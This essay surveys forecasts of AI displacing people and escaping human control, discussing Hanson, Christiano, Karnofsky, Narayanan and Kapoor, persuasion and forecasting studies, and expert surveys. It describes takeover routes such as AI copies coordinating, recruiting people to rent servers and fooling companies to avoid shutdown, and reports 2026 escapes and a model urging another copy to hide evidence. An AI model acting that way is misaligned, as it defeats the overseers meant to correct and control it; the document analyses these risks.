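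If competitors agreed to slow down together, each would lose less by doing so. Such an agreement might be illegal, because it could count as collusion, and OpenAI has asked American lawmakers whether it would be allowed. A longer Chinese version of the UA.News article, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, reports this and adds that Nvidia's chief executive, whose company sells AI chips, doesn't think the industry needs to slow down. OpenAI has proposed limiting how far AI may surpass human intelligence and raising that limit as safety methods improve. It hasn't explained what role governments would play or what would happen to a company that broke the limit.

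The American government's main response so far has been voluntary. On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document calls for each company to have internal controls, an internal safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee that follows up on problems. EdexLive's *Washington voluntary safety pact leaves tech giants to police their own superintelligence* points out that none of this is legally enforceable.

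The White House met the companies again on 3 December to agree on dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies are to hire external auditors by the end of December and have minimum standards for internal controls in place by the end of January 2027. The January deadline is four months after the signing, which is quick for a government. But in Davidson's model, four months is about a ninth of the time AI takes to go from a fifth of all jobs to all of them.

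### Losses that cause no incident

Warnings work best for failures like those of 2026. When an agent enters a computer without permission, the owner can complain, investigators can read the records, and nearly everyone agrees that it shouldn't have happened. Early failures of the systems in Christiano's "bang" could provide similar warnings, as could the control problems Hanson expects in individual ventures. But fixing these failures one at a time would not show whether society could survive many at once. A year with fewer incidents would also be hard to interpret, because the systems might have learned to avoid detection.

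Displacement should also be visible in wages and employment, though perhaps late. Governments could still tax and redistribute after jobs started to disappear, as long as workers and voters had enough power to insist on it.

The human share of wealth and influence can shrink without any incident. Every company that replaces its staff may be acting legally and benefiting its customers. The pauses of 2026 were meant to make models more secure and better behaved, but a well-behaved model can replace an official or a soldier more easily than an unreliable one.

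People may not agree that losing this influence would be a failure. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in November that AI development must preserve "humanity's control over its own future". But Lotz cites reporting that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to safely hand authority to superintelligent systems rather than fight to keep it. Amodei has disputed that reporting and rejects the idea that humans should surrender their free will to AI. Another security incident would do little to settle this disagreement.

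## Which returns to intelligence do these forecasts still need?

Every forecast of displacement or lost control assumes that more thinking achieves more. The *returns to intelligence* are how much more a person, firm or AI achieves from a given increase in thinking ability or in the amount of thinking done. Hanson, Christiano and Yudkowsky all expect large returns, but from different uses of thinking, so evidence against one forecast may not count against another.

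A smarter single mind might find a proof that a thousand ordinary mathematicians would miss. More minds, or faster ones, can also get more done, even if none of them is better than a good human worker. Using AI for AI research adds another return, because each improvement can speed up the search for the next. Thinking can also help someone gain power over other people by persuading them, predicting what they will do or outmanoeuvring them, though an AI could be brilliant at chemistry without being good at this.

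| Forecast | A smarter single mind | More or faster minds | AI research on AI | Gaining power over people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foom | Probably high | Helpful | Must be high | High, if the winner is to dominate |
| Emulation economy | No better than the best humans | Must be high | Not needed | Not needed |
| Whimper story | AI must become hard for people to follow | Helpful | Not needed, but would speed things up | Must be high |
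| Comprehensive AI services | High within each task | Helpful | High, but spread over many services | Not needed |
| Gradual disempowerment | About human level in most jobs | Must be high | Not needed | Helpful |

Runaway self-improvement is unlikely if r, the measure of returns to AI research, is well below 1. Hanson's forecast of an emulation economy would still stand, because that economy grows by copying workers. The scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe requires only machines that do ordinary jobs well and cheaply enough for firms and governments to stop needing people.

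Christiano's whimper story depends on AI that can out-argue and out-plan the people who are supposed to correct it. If overseers could follow its reasoning, they would keep spotting bad measures and fixing them. Hanson told AI Impacts that any large social change can redistribute wealth, and that he didn't see why AI would do so more than other changes, or more suddenly. AI that was much better than people at winning arguments and making plans would be one reason to expect a larger or more sudden redistribution.

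### Several hundred million copies

Holden Karnofsky makes the clearest case that the number of AIs could matter more than how intelligent each one is. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on his blog Cold Takes, he imagines an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do, and no more. He sets aside the usual picture of a superintelligence that invents weapons nobody has thought of.

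Karnofsky assumes that training this AI takes 10^30 calculations and that running one copy takes 10^14 calculations a second. Dividing the first number by the second gives 10^16 seconds of work, or about 300 million years. The company that trained the AI could therefore use the computing power it used for training to run several hundred million copies for a year each. That is more than a thousand times the staff of Google and between 5 and 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and look for ways to run more copies on each one.

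He took these figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, choosing ones that fit AI arriving around 2036. He assumed a running cost one tenth of the report's central estimate. With the central estimate and the same training cost, the company could run about 30 million copies, still more than ten times the number of people in the American armed forces. The count would fall further if the AI reached human level only by thinking at length about every step, because each copy would then cost more to run. Trammell and Korinek estimated that all the Nvidia chips of early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers. The exact number is very uncertain, but any of these figures would make a workforce of many millions plausible.

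Such a workforce would have little chance of defeating humanity without coordination, however large it was. Around 1900, Britain governed nearly 300 million people in India with a few thousand officials and a fairly small army. Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that, "for some weird reason", people keep building AI systems that coordinate to overthrow them, and he postpones the question of why the systems would do so.

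Copies of one model might organise more easily than a human population, since they share their training and can exchange messages quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts to get another copy to hide evidence are a small sign that copies may try to cooperate. But different companies would own the copies and give them competing jobs. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power between companies won't help if all the AI systems share goals that humans don't and are willing to work together. This is true, but it assumes that the systems share goals, which is less likely in a world with many different AI systems.

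People could also switch the computers off, but Karnofsky thinks the copies would need only a modest amount of property safe from shutdown. They might recruit people to rent servers for them, fool a company into thinking its machines were doing ordinary work, or make a deal with a government. If people kept human-level AI scarce, he thinks a single escaped copy could be even more dangerous, because it would face little competition for computers to copy itself onto. Carl Shulman, who also commented on Christiano's essay, compares that world to dry tinder.

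All these plans require some skill at gaining power over people, but only about as much as a competent human fraudster has. Doing it at scale without anyone noticing is the difficult part, because hundreds of millions of copies need large data centres. Displacement requires neither that skill nor secrecy. Millions of AI workers who never cooperate with each other and always obey their owners would still compete with people for jobs, so Karnofsky's arithmetic is better evidence for Hanson's forecast than for a takeover.

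### The slowest step

A skeptic can accept that there will be millions of copies of an AI and still doubt that they would achieve much. A researcher can think of a new drug in an afternoon, but testing whether it keeps patients alive for five years takes five years. Thinking harder doesn't open a mine, get a building permit or deliver steel any sooner. Some events also depend too much on chance for anyone to predict them well. These limits apply to intelligent machines as much as to people, so the returns to thinking should diminish for both.

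Suppose a process takes 100 days, and AI makes 90 days of the work instant. If nothing can shorten the other 10 days, output rises at most tenfold, however clever the AI is. If thinking takes up only 10 of the 100 days, making it instant raises output by just 11 percent. But even a tenfold rise is large, since an economy growing 3 percent a year takes nearly eighty years to achieve it.

Economists call the steps that hold back everything else *weak links*. Aghion, Jones and Jones argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that growth may depend less on what we do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Farm machinery, for example, has made food so cheap that farming is now a small part of the economy, while services that are hard to speed up have become a larger one. In one of their examples, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks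 each year. People end up doing almost none of the tasks but still earn about two thirds of all income, because the few tasks left to them are essential and expensive.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give a formula for what happens if machines become infinitely good at some tasks and nothing else changes:

New output ÷ old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Here s is the share of today's spending that goes on those tasks. The exponent depends on σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1, and automating 90 percent of the economy raises output tenfold, as in the 100-day process. Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3 and estimate that work done at a computer makes up about a third of spending.

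| σ | Software (2% of spending) | All work done at a computer (a third) | 90% of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Up about 1% | Up just under 20% | 2.7 times as much |
| 0.5 | Up 2% | Up 50% | 10 times as much |
| 0.75 | Up 6% | 3.4 times as much | 1,000 times as much |

These estimates understate the gains in an economy with time to adjust, because the formula holds fixed the number of people working on the remaining tasks. If programmers and accountants who lost their jobs became nurses and electricians, output would rise further.

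Jones and Tonetti also simulate a future in which automation and research speed each other up. If machines keep improving at the rate they have across private business, growth rises from about 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030. If they also eventually take over every task, output becomes infinite around 2060. No real economy can produce an infinite amount, but the date shows how long a few human tasks can delay an explosion even when everything else improves quickly.

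Their formula is simple algebra, but their historical evidence is less reliable. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over in the past, a measurement they call "heroic". From its answers, they estimate that machines in private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If ChatGPT reported twice as much automation as there really was, the estimate drops to 0.1 percentage points. They describe the paper as preliminary.

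Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks weak links explain most of the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI researchers. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor objects that Jones and Tonetti assume too late a date for automation. Their fastest scenario has the economy growing 13 percent a year by 2040, while Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 percent. The history of private business can't settle this disagreement, because no business has had a machine that could do most office work.

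### Physical limits and human limits

Slow growth is comforting only if people are still needed, which depends on what causes the delay. Physical limits, such as the time a chemical reaction takes, slow growth without protecting anyone's job. Suppose ten chemists in a laboratory run a reaction that takes a day. If AI plans the experiments and robots carry them out, the reaction still takes a day, but the laboratory no longer needs the chemists.

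Slow permits and limited electricity may even make things worse for workers. Barnett argues that they push human pay down, while a low-risk skeptic may cite them as reasons why AI won't transform the economy quickly.

Tasks that only people can do have the opposite effect. As everything else gets cheaper, those tasks become more valuable, and the people who do them can ask for higher pay or threaten to stop. Jones and Tonetti give examples that may need people for several decades, such as helping a confused patient with dementia through the night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. In their model, workers eventually receive all the income if 3 percent of tasks always require people, while owners of machines receive all of it if machines can eventually do everything.

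When machines improve at the pace of private business, growth in these two futures looks the same for the next 75 years, so slow growth in the coming decades would be poor evidence about whether people will be needed in the end.

People could also keep their jobs without being needed. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, separates bottleneck work, which growth depends on, from supplementary work, which it doesn't. Once computers can do all economically valuable work, he expects them to take over all bottleneck work, though people may keep some supplementary work. Pay would then approach the value of the computing power needed to do the same work, and labour's share of income would fall towards zero. According to Fortune (2026), he suggests that much of today's work may never be automated because growth doesn't depend on it.

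Jobs of this kind could be secure, but the people doing them would have little influence, because they could all strike without slowing growth. So a human bottleneck protects both wages and influence only if the rest of the economy needs the work.

Other tasks stay with humans because of law or custom. A country might require a human judge, or a human director who signs every contract. Such rules last as long as people are willing to defend them, and they preserve control only if the human understands what they are approving. A director who signs 500 AI-written contracts a day still has a paid job but no longer makes the decisions.

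Weak links also limit what AI can build more than what it can damage. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that a chain fails when one link breaks, so weak links may speed up the risks of AI even while they delay the benefits. Someone whose AI was superhuman only at software could use it to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. So an AI could give its user a great deal of power through threats long before it added much to economic growth.

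### Can AI out-argue people?

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that greater intelligence will give AI much power over people. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that people already perform close to the limit at some important tasks because the outcomes depend so much on chance. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. If they are right, AI systems will have trouble escaping human control through persuasion.

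The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), whose first results were released in June. Across four experiments, AI systems and human persuaders tried to persuade 6,923 people in nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted about something unrelated to politics.

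| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, averaged eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For coaching, they spent eight more hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by about one point, which could easily be chance.

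The AI's advantage came from quantity. It wrote replies averaging 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Matching coached champions is impressive, but the AI's lead over them came from faster thinking and writing rather than greater intelligence. This result counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that speed is irrelevant in most areas.

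Hackenburg and colleagues then tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

This doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because they limited it to acts against a person's own interest. They had objected to an earlier test in which people gave up a £20 bonus, since people often give to charity willingly. *AI is Not Normal Technology* claims that their prediction is already failing, citing debates won by GPT-4 and cases that link suicides to conversations with AI. But losing a debate doesn't harm a person's interests, and the suicides don't show that AI is more persuasive than trained people, so the prediction remains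 largely untested.

In Christiano's story, however, an overseer only has to believe, wrongly, that a system is working well, and nobody has to act knowingly against their own interest. The study's findings on this kind of mistake are more worrying. The number of claims a persuader made predicted its success better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many claims were false.

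The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4. After about four and a half months, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. One conversation is therefore unlikely to change many minds permanently, though an adviser people consult every day could keep renewing its influence.

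Overseers should also be harder to persuade than paid participants in an online survey. The AI's lead over humans was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. An expert can take a week to check a claim, or ask another AI. Limiting the length and speed of the AI's arguments removed its advantage in the experiment, and a company could do the same, though it would lose some useful information.

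### Can AI out-plan people?

To out-plan people, an AI has to predict what they will do. In February 2026, professional forecasters were still ahead of AI on the forecasting site Metaculus, and Metaculus (2026) projected that AI could overtake them by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI was roughly level with *superforecasters*, the people with the best forecasting records, on its own set of questions. The institute had previously projected that this would happen about a year later. On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

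*Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares the tournament results to exhibition matches rather than strict contests between humans and machines. The forecaster estimates that AI can do a week's research in half an hour. For example, Preseen's system read official election results in Amharic to answer a question about Ethiopia, which few human entrants would have had the patience to do. Here, too, the AI seems to gain more from speed than from judgment, and the forecaster thinks its judgment is still generally worse than a person's.

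Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has survived so far, because matching the best humans is not the same as meaningfully outperforming them. If the best humans are close to the limit of forecasting accuracy, AI should catch up with them and then stall. But AI would also match them on its way to going much further, so results from the next year or two will be more informative. In 2015, the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could judge events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. Ordinary forecasters were clearly far from the limit, but nobody knows whether superforecasters are.

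Good forecasts can make money. Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers made $1.94 million from $35 in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. That was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so it probably involved a lot of luck. FutureSearch, another forecasting company, had gained 6 percent since June on a portfolio of $100,000. The forecasting company Mantic has worked for the British government, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. For now, the people who buy these predictions get any power that comes from them.

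An AI that wanted to outmanoeuvre its overseers would have to predict how people would react to each action it could take. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on such conditional questions in about late 2025, and it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts there expect gradual improvement, but in November 2026 they still thought AI was worse at these questions than the best superforecasters. Working out how to change an election result is also harder than predicting the winner, and nobody has yet shown that AI is good at it.

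## Where do these forecasters part from skeptics who think the risk is low?

Like Hanson, and like Kulveit and colleagues, Narayanan and Kapoor expect enormous change, but they think people will still be needed and in charge while it happens. They don't consider themselves AI skeptics. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and place their expectations about jobs at the more aggressive end of the range among economists who study the subject. Even an AI that could out-plan people would change little until people put it to work, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect that to take decades.

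### Decades between an invention and its effects

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI helps or harms people when somebody uses it, not when a company develops it. Before then, a new ability has to pass through several stages, each of which limits how quickly it can come into use. The examples below come from Narayanan's slides, which he based on his and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

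| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| New methods | Language models | Research problems nobody has solved yet |
| Products | An AI code editor | Making an ability reliable enough to sell |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Learning and habit |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Laws, contracts and the way organisations work |

The essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute describes a product that failed at the second stage. Epic, which makes hospital software, had a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the model was partly detecting that a doctor had noticed the problem.

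Later stages can take far longer. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor also find that AI often speeds up parts of a job that weren't slowing it down, because earlier software had already delivered the easy gains.

Skeptics who think the risk is low believe that people who see AI spreading at record speed confuse access to a tool with use of it. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of users used one on any given day. Surveys found that most American doctors used AI, but those uses included transcribing dictated notes. About 12 percent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before.

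Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Narayanan and Kapoor report that use of thinking models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, so one company removed a barrier that had lasted nearly a year by changing a default. Habits slow adoption less when a company can build the new behaviour into a product people already use. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months but had only about 200 million a year later, though it has since passed 800 million weekly users.

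In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, superintelligence emerges inside a research lab, which avoids these delays. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts this with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that researchers need feedback from real use before they can make the next advance. If that is right, slow adoption also slows the technology itself.

### People whose job is to control AI

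Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking that they do it. Factory machinery changed manual work in a similar way, when people who had lifted loads learned to operate cranes.

They also think people can keep AI under control without aligning it first. Companies can limit what a system can access, monitor it, keep backups and install automatic cut-offs, much as they already guard against faulty equipment and dishonest staff. Narayanan and Kapoor say this doesn't seem particularly hard, but *AI is Not Normal Technology* disputes this.

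The 2026 escapes at OpenAI are evidence for both sides. OpenAI has more experience running such systems than almost anyone, and they still escaped, so this kind of control is harder than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. But its engineers could fix the flaws they found without first solving alignment.

They say little about recursive self-improvement because they don't think it would lead to superintelligence. They argue that the main limits on AI's power are outside the system, such as the need for permits, customers and physical experiments, and that an AI can't remove them by rewriting its own code. In a footnote to their guide, they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement is achieved.

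Narayanan and Kapoor make no forecast for the period after AI has become far more advanced and people mostly supervise it. They compare making one to trying to predict electricity at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Hanson at one point expected human-level AI in about 2150, so he and they could both be right about the next fifty years. Their disagreement with Kulveit and colleagues is sharper, because *Gradual Disempowerment* describes humans losing influence through the same kind of slow, piecemeal adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor find reassuring.

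Narayanan and Kapoor describe the core of their thesis as almost tautological, and they call it a prescription as well as a prediction. That makes it hard to test, because if AI adoption were fast, Narayanan and Kapoor could say that people had failed to use the control they had.

### Thorstad's case against the singularity

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a narrower argument in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He rejects the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Such a rise requires growth that keeps accelerating for a long time. In a model by Bostrom, for instance, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

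Fast growth often levels off. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve of accelerating growth to world population. It implied an infinite number of people by 2026, but there are a little over eight billion. Thorstad therefore wants strong evidence that accelerating growth in AI would last, and he doesn't think defenders of that claim have provided any.

He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish get caught first. In the 1950s, drug companies got more than forty new drugs approved in the United States for every billion dollars of research, after inflation. By the 2000s they got fewer than one. Computer chips kept doubling in capacity every two years between 1971 and 2014, but only because the industry increased its research effort eighteenfold.

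The chip figures don't support his conclusion as well as the drug figures do. In 43 years chip capacity doubled about 21 times, while effort grew eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of capacity. An r of 5 for AI software would be far above the threshold for runaway growth, even though each step took more effort than the last. An explosion is therefore possible even if ideas get harder to find, as long as each one helps enough with finding the next. Economists have not yet settled whether AI software is more like chips or like drugs.

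Thorstad's argument also does little to counter the gradual forecasts. Hanson's emulation economy and the world of *Gradual Disempowerment* require only AI of roughly human ability, and Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may come close to human intelligence. In a footnote, he separates the singularity from weaker economic claims about AI, which he considers highly contentious but worth taking seriously.

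### What careful skeptics expect

The best evidence on why people disagree comes from a Forecasting Research Institute experiment, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. The experiment brought together eleven people worried about AI and eleven skeptics for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were experts in relevant fields. The worried participants were all experts, and were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The median skeptic spent 80 hours reading, debating and forecasting, and the median worried participant spent 31.

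At the start, the median skeptic gave a 0.1 percent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 25 percent. At the end, the medians were 0.12 and 20 percent. Both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, so the gap wasn't due to misunderstanding.

Both groups expected AI to become very capable. The skeptics gave a 90 percent chance that by 2100 it would exceed human thinking in more than 95 percent of economically relevant areas, and the worried group gave 88 percent. But the skeptics thought the remaining tasks could be important and hard to automate, as with self-driving cars, and that physical abilities would lag behind mental ones. They also gave a 20 percent chance that people would build such an AI but not use it widely, for example because of its cost or a collective decision, compared with the worried group's 4 percent.

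Rosenberg and colleagues also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future and have at least as much power over humans as humans now have over other species. The worried group's median answer was 2045. The skeptics' median was 2450, and three of the eleven answered "never".

The two groups were much closer on whether something terrible would happen within a thousand years. The table gives each group's median estimate of the chance of extinction caused by AI, the loss of half of humanity, or a collapse in average well-being.

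| Period | Skeptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time before 3023 | 30% | 40% |

The skeptics' rows add up to more than their total because each figure is the median answer to a separate question. Most of these skeptics are not confident that humans will stay in charge forever, but they think dangerous change will probably take centuries.

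The definition of catastrophe matters here too. Rosenberg and colleagues counted only extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A rich and healthy humanity that had permanently lost control would not count, so a forecaster could accept everything in *Gradual Disempowerment* and still put the risk of catastrophe at 0.1 percent.

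The group was small, and its members were chosen because they disagreed. They made these forecasts before coding agents became common. Many of the skeptics considered their own estimates worryingly high. One thought a 1 percent chance of 60 percent of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25 percent chance.

### What would change their minds

Few of the near-term events that Rosenberg and colleagues asked about would bring the two groups much closer. The most promising was a finding by METR or a similar group, by 2030, that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the lab. The median skeptic gave this a 1 percent chance and would raise their estimate of catastrophe from about 0.1 percent to 1 percent if it happened. If it didn't, the median worried participant would lower their estimate from 25 to about 23 percent. For a typical pair of one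 skeptic and one worried participant, learning whether it happened was expected to close only about a twentieth of the gap.

The 2026 escapes come closer to this than a 1 percent forecast would suggest, but leaving a test environment is easier than surviving outside it while people try to shut the system down.

Economic news would do even less to resolve the disagreement. More than half of each group thought that American growth above 4 percent a year had no bearing on the risk. The worried group saw a 43 percent chance that world growth would exceed 15 percent in some year before 2070, a rate at which the economy doubles in five years, and the skeptics saw a 2 percent chance. But ten participants thought such growth would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. The eight reasoned that people would have to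 control a powerful AI well to profit from it so much.

Evidence on the gradual forecasts has to be more specific, and four questions separate them from the low-risk view.

| Question | Would favour the low-risk view | Would favour the gradual forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Will people still be needed? | Workers whose tasks AI takes over move into well-paid work directing it | Their pay falls and no comparable work appears |
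| Will owners keep human checks? | Companies that drop checks lose customers and lawsuits | Companies that drop checks grow faster, and nobody stops them |
| How long will it take? | Ordinary firms take decades to use new abilities well | They take a year or two |
| Will institutions adapt? | Governments pass binding rules and protect people's influence | Rules stay voluntary or deal only with accidents |

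The best evidence on jobs comes from programming. Engineers at AI companies increasingly direct and check coding agents, as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. The number of programmers has held up fairly well, and Anthropic's head of economics has seen no significant effect on American jobs overall. But if one person can supervise work that used to take ten, employment holds up only if customers want ten times as much of it. AI is also learning to check other AI, which could reduce the need for human supervisors.

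Human checks are harder to track, because companies rarely announce that they have removed one. Narayanan and Kapoor think carelessness is bad for business, citing Waymo, whose self-driving cars have outlasted those of less careful rivals. Malpractice law, professional codes and regulators discourage doctors from handing decisions to a chatbot. In software, where mistakes usually do less harm, customers already pay for agents that work for hours without asking anyone.

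The evidence from Waymo applies to checks that prevent accidents. A company might remove a human check because the machine makes fewer mistakes than the person did, and no customer or court would punish the company. Kulveit and colleagues worry about sensible decisions like this, and better control of AI would make them more common.

The 2026 figures mostly support Narayanan and Kapoor on timing, since few executives in the survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite had noticed any effect from AI on productivity or employment. AI companies are an exception, because OpenAI's researchers took up coding agents within months. But these researchers know the technology unusually well and face few legal obstacles, so their pace is a poor guide to how fast places with more obstacles, such as hospitals, will adopt AI.

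Narayanan told Persuasion that many of his disagreements are with people who expect the transformation within a year or two, which would make normal policy much harder to use. According to a comment under *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, he would revise his view significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. Coding agents arguably meet that standard for programmers, but most office workers still have to figure out for themselves what AI can do.

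Institutions have so far responded to AI faster than usual but without much force. The American accord, for example, came quickly but is voluntary. The AI scientist Yann LeCun is more hopeful. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks his case into premises. He expects researchers to build systems as smart as a cat first and then gradually smarter ones, adding guardrails as they go. He also thinks the urge to dominate comes from being a social species, and that nobody has much reason to build it into a machine. Finally, he expects people to have AI assistants that filter out manipulation the way a spam filter removes junk email.

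Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, mock writers who treat advanced AI as a magical solvent that will dissolve human institutions. This is a fair criticism of some stories about superintelligence. But in *Gradual Disempowerment*, parliaments, courts and companies keep working after they have stopped depending on people, so their resilience doesn't protect anyone.

LeCun's guardrails have a similar gap. They could stop an AI from disobeying its owner, but the owner could still use it to replace a workforce or an army. Few people who think the risk is low have explained what would make governments listen to citizens whose work they no longer need. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid the problem because they expect people to be needed for as far ahead as anyone can usefully plan.

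### How experts weigh gradual and sudden scenarios

In 2020 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance how an existential catastrophe from AI would probably happen, if one did. Seventy-five replied, and the results appeared in 2021 as *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. The options included a takeover by a single superintelligence, both parts of Christiano's *What failure looks like*, war made worse by AI, and deliberate misuse.

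The respondents disagreed widely about which scenario was most likely, and most were very unsure of their own answers. Even among these specialists, the sudden takeover was only one of several serious possibilities. But they had chosen to work on the dangers of AI, and the survey couldn't show how likely any catastrophe was.

Later surveys have mostly been about speed. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, the median respondent thought there was about an even chance that the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct, and a 60 percent chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within thirty years of reaching human level. Thirty years is far too long for runaway self-improvement, though quick by the standards of earlier technologies.

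In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about AI progress up to 2030. On average, they gave a 23 percent chance to a rapid scenario, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. They gave 28 percent to a slow scenario, in which AI remains a helpful assistant, and about half to something in between. Critics objected that the question's wording and framing may have affected the answers. Someone who expects slow progress might also still think humans will eventually lose control, so these numbers don't measure support for the gradual scenarios.

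### Would being replaced by AI be a loss?

In most of these surveys, Hanson would look like a skeptic who thinks the risk is low. In his 2023 essay *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, he put the chance of a disastrous foom at much less than 1 percent because it requires many unlikely things at once. An AI would have to find a far faster way to improve itself, one that worked for nearly all tasks and kept working over many orders of magnitude of improvement. It would also have to turn from a tool into an agent, and its goals would have to change radically without its owners noticing.

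Hanson's low figure depends heavily on treating the conditions behind it as mostly separate. To use invented numbers, if six independent conditions each have a 40 percent chance, all six hold only 0.4 percent of the time. But the conditions may not be independent. An AI that improved itself very quickly would probably improve at many tasks, and its owners would have less time to notice a change. If the first condition still has a 40 percent chance but each of the others has a 70 percent chance once the earlier ones hold, the chance that all six hold is nearly 7 percent.

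Hanson's forecast of displacement doesn't depend on any of them. He expects machines to take over nearly all work and, in the long run, to decide what happens, and he doesn't think this would be a tragedy. He regards AIs as our "mind children", the title of a 1988 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec. They would come out of our civilisation, learn from our writing and inherit many of our ways of thinking. Their values would probably drift away from ours, but so would those of our biological descendants. He suspects that people who treat AIs as invaders are partly prejudiced against machine minds and partly afraid of change.

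If an emulation economy went through forty generations in a calendar year, a human would see 2,000 generations of emulations in fifty years. About as many human generations separate us from people who lived 50,000 years ago. Those people would find us very strange, but hardly anyone thinks we wronged them by existing.

Hanson also does not think that people could keep things as they are by refusing to build AI. *Robin Hanson*, an episode of Faggella's podcast about what should come after humanity, presents Hanson's warning that our civilisation is losing its ability to adapt. Unless civilisation changes course radically, Hanson expects the present world order to collapse and a more adaptive successor to replace it.

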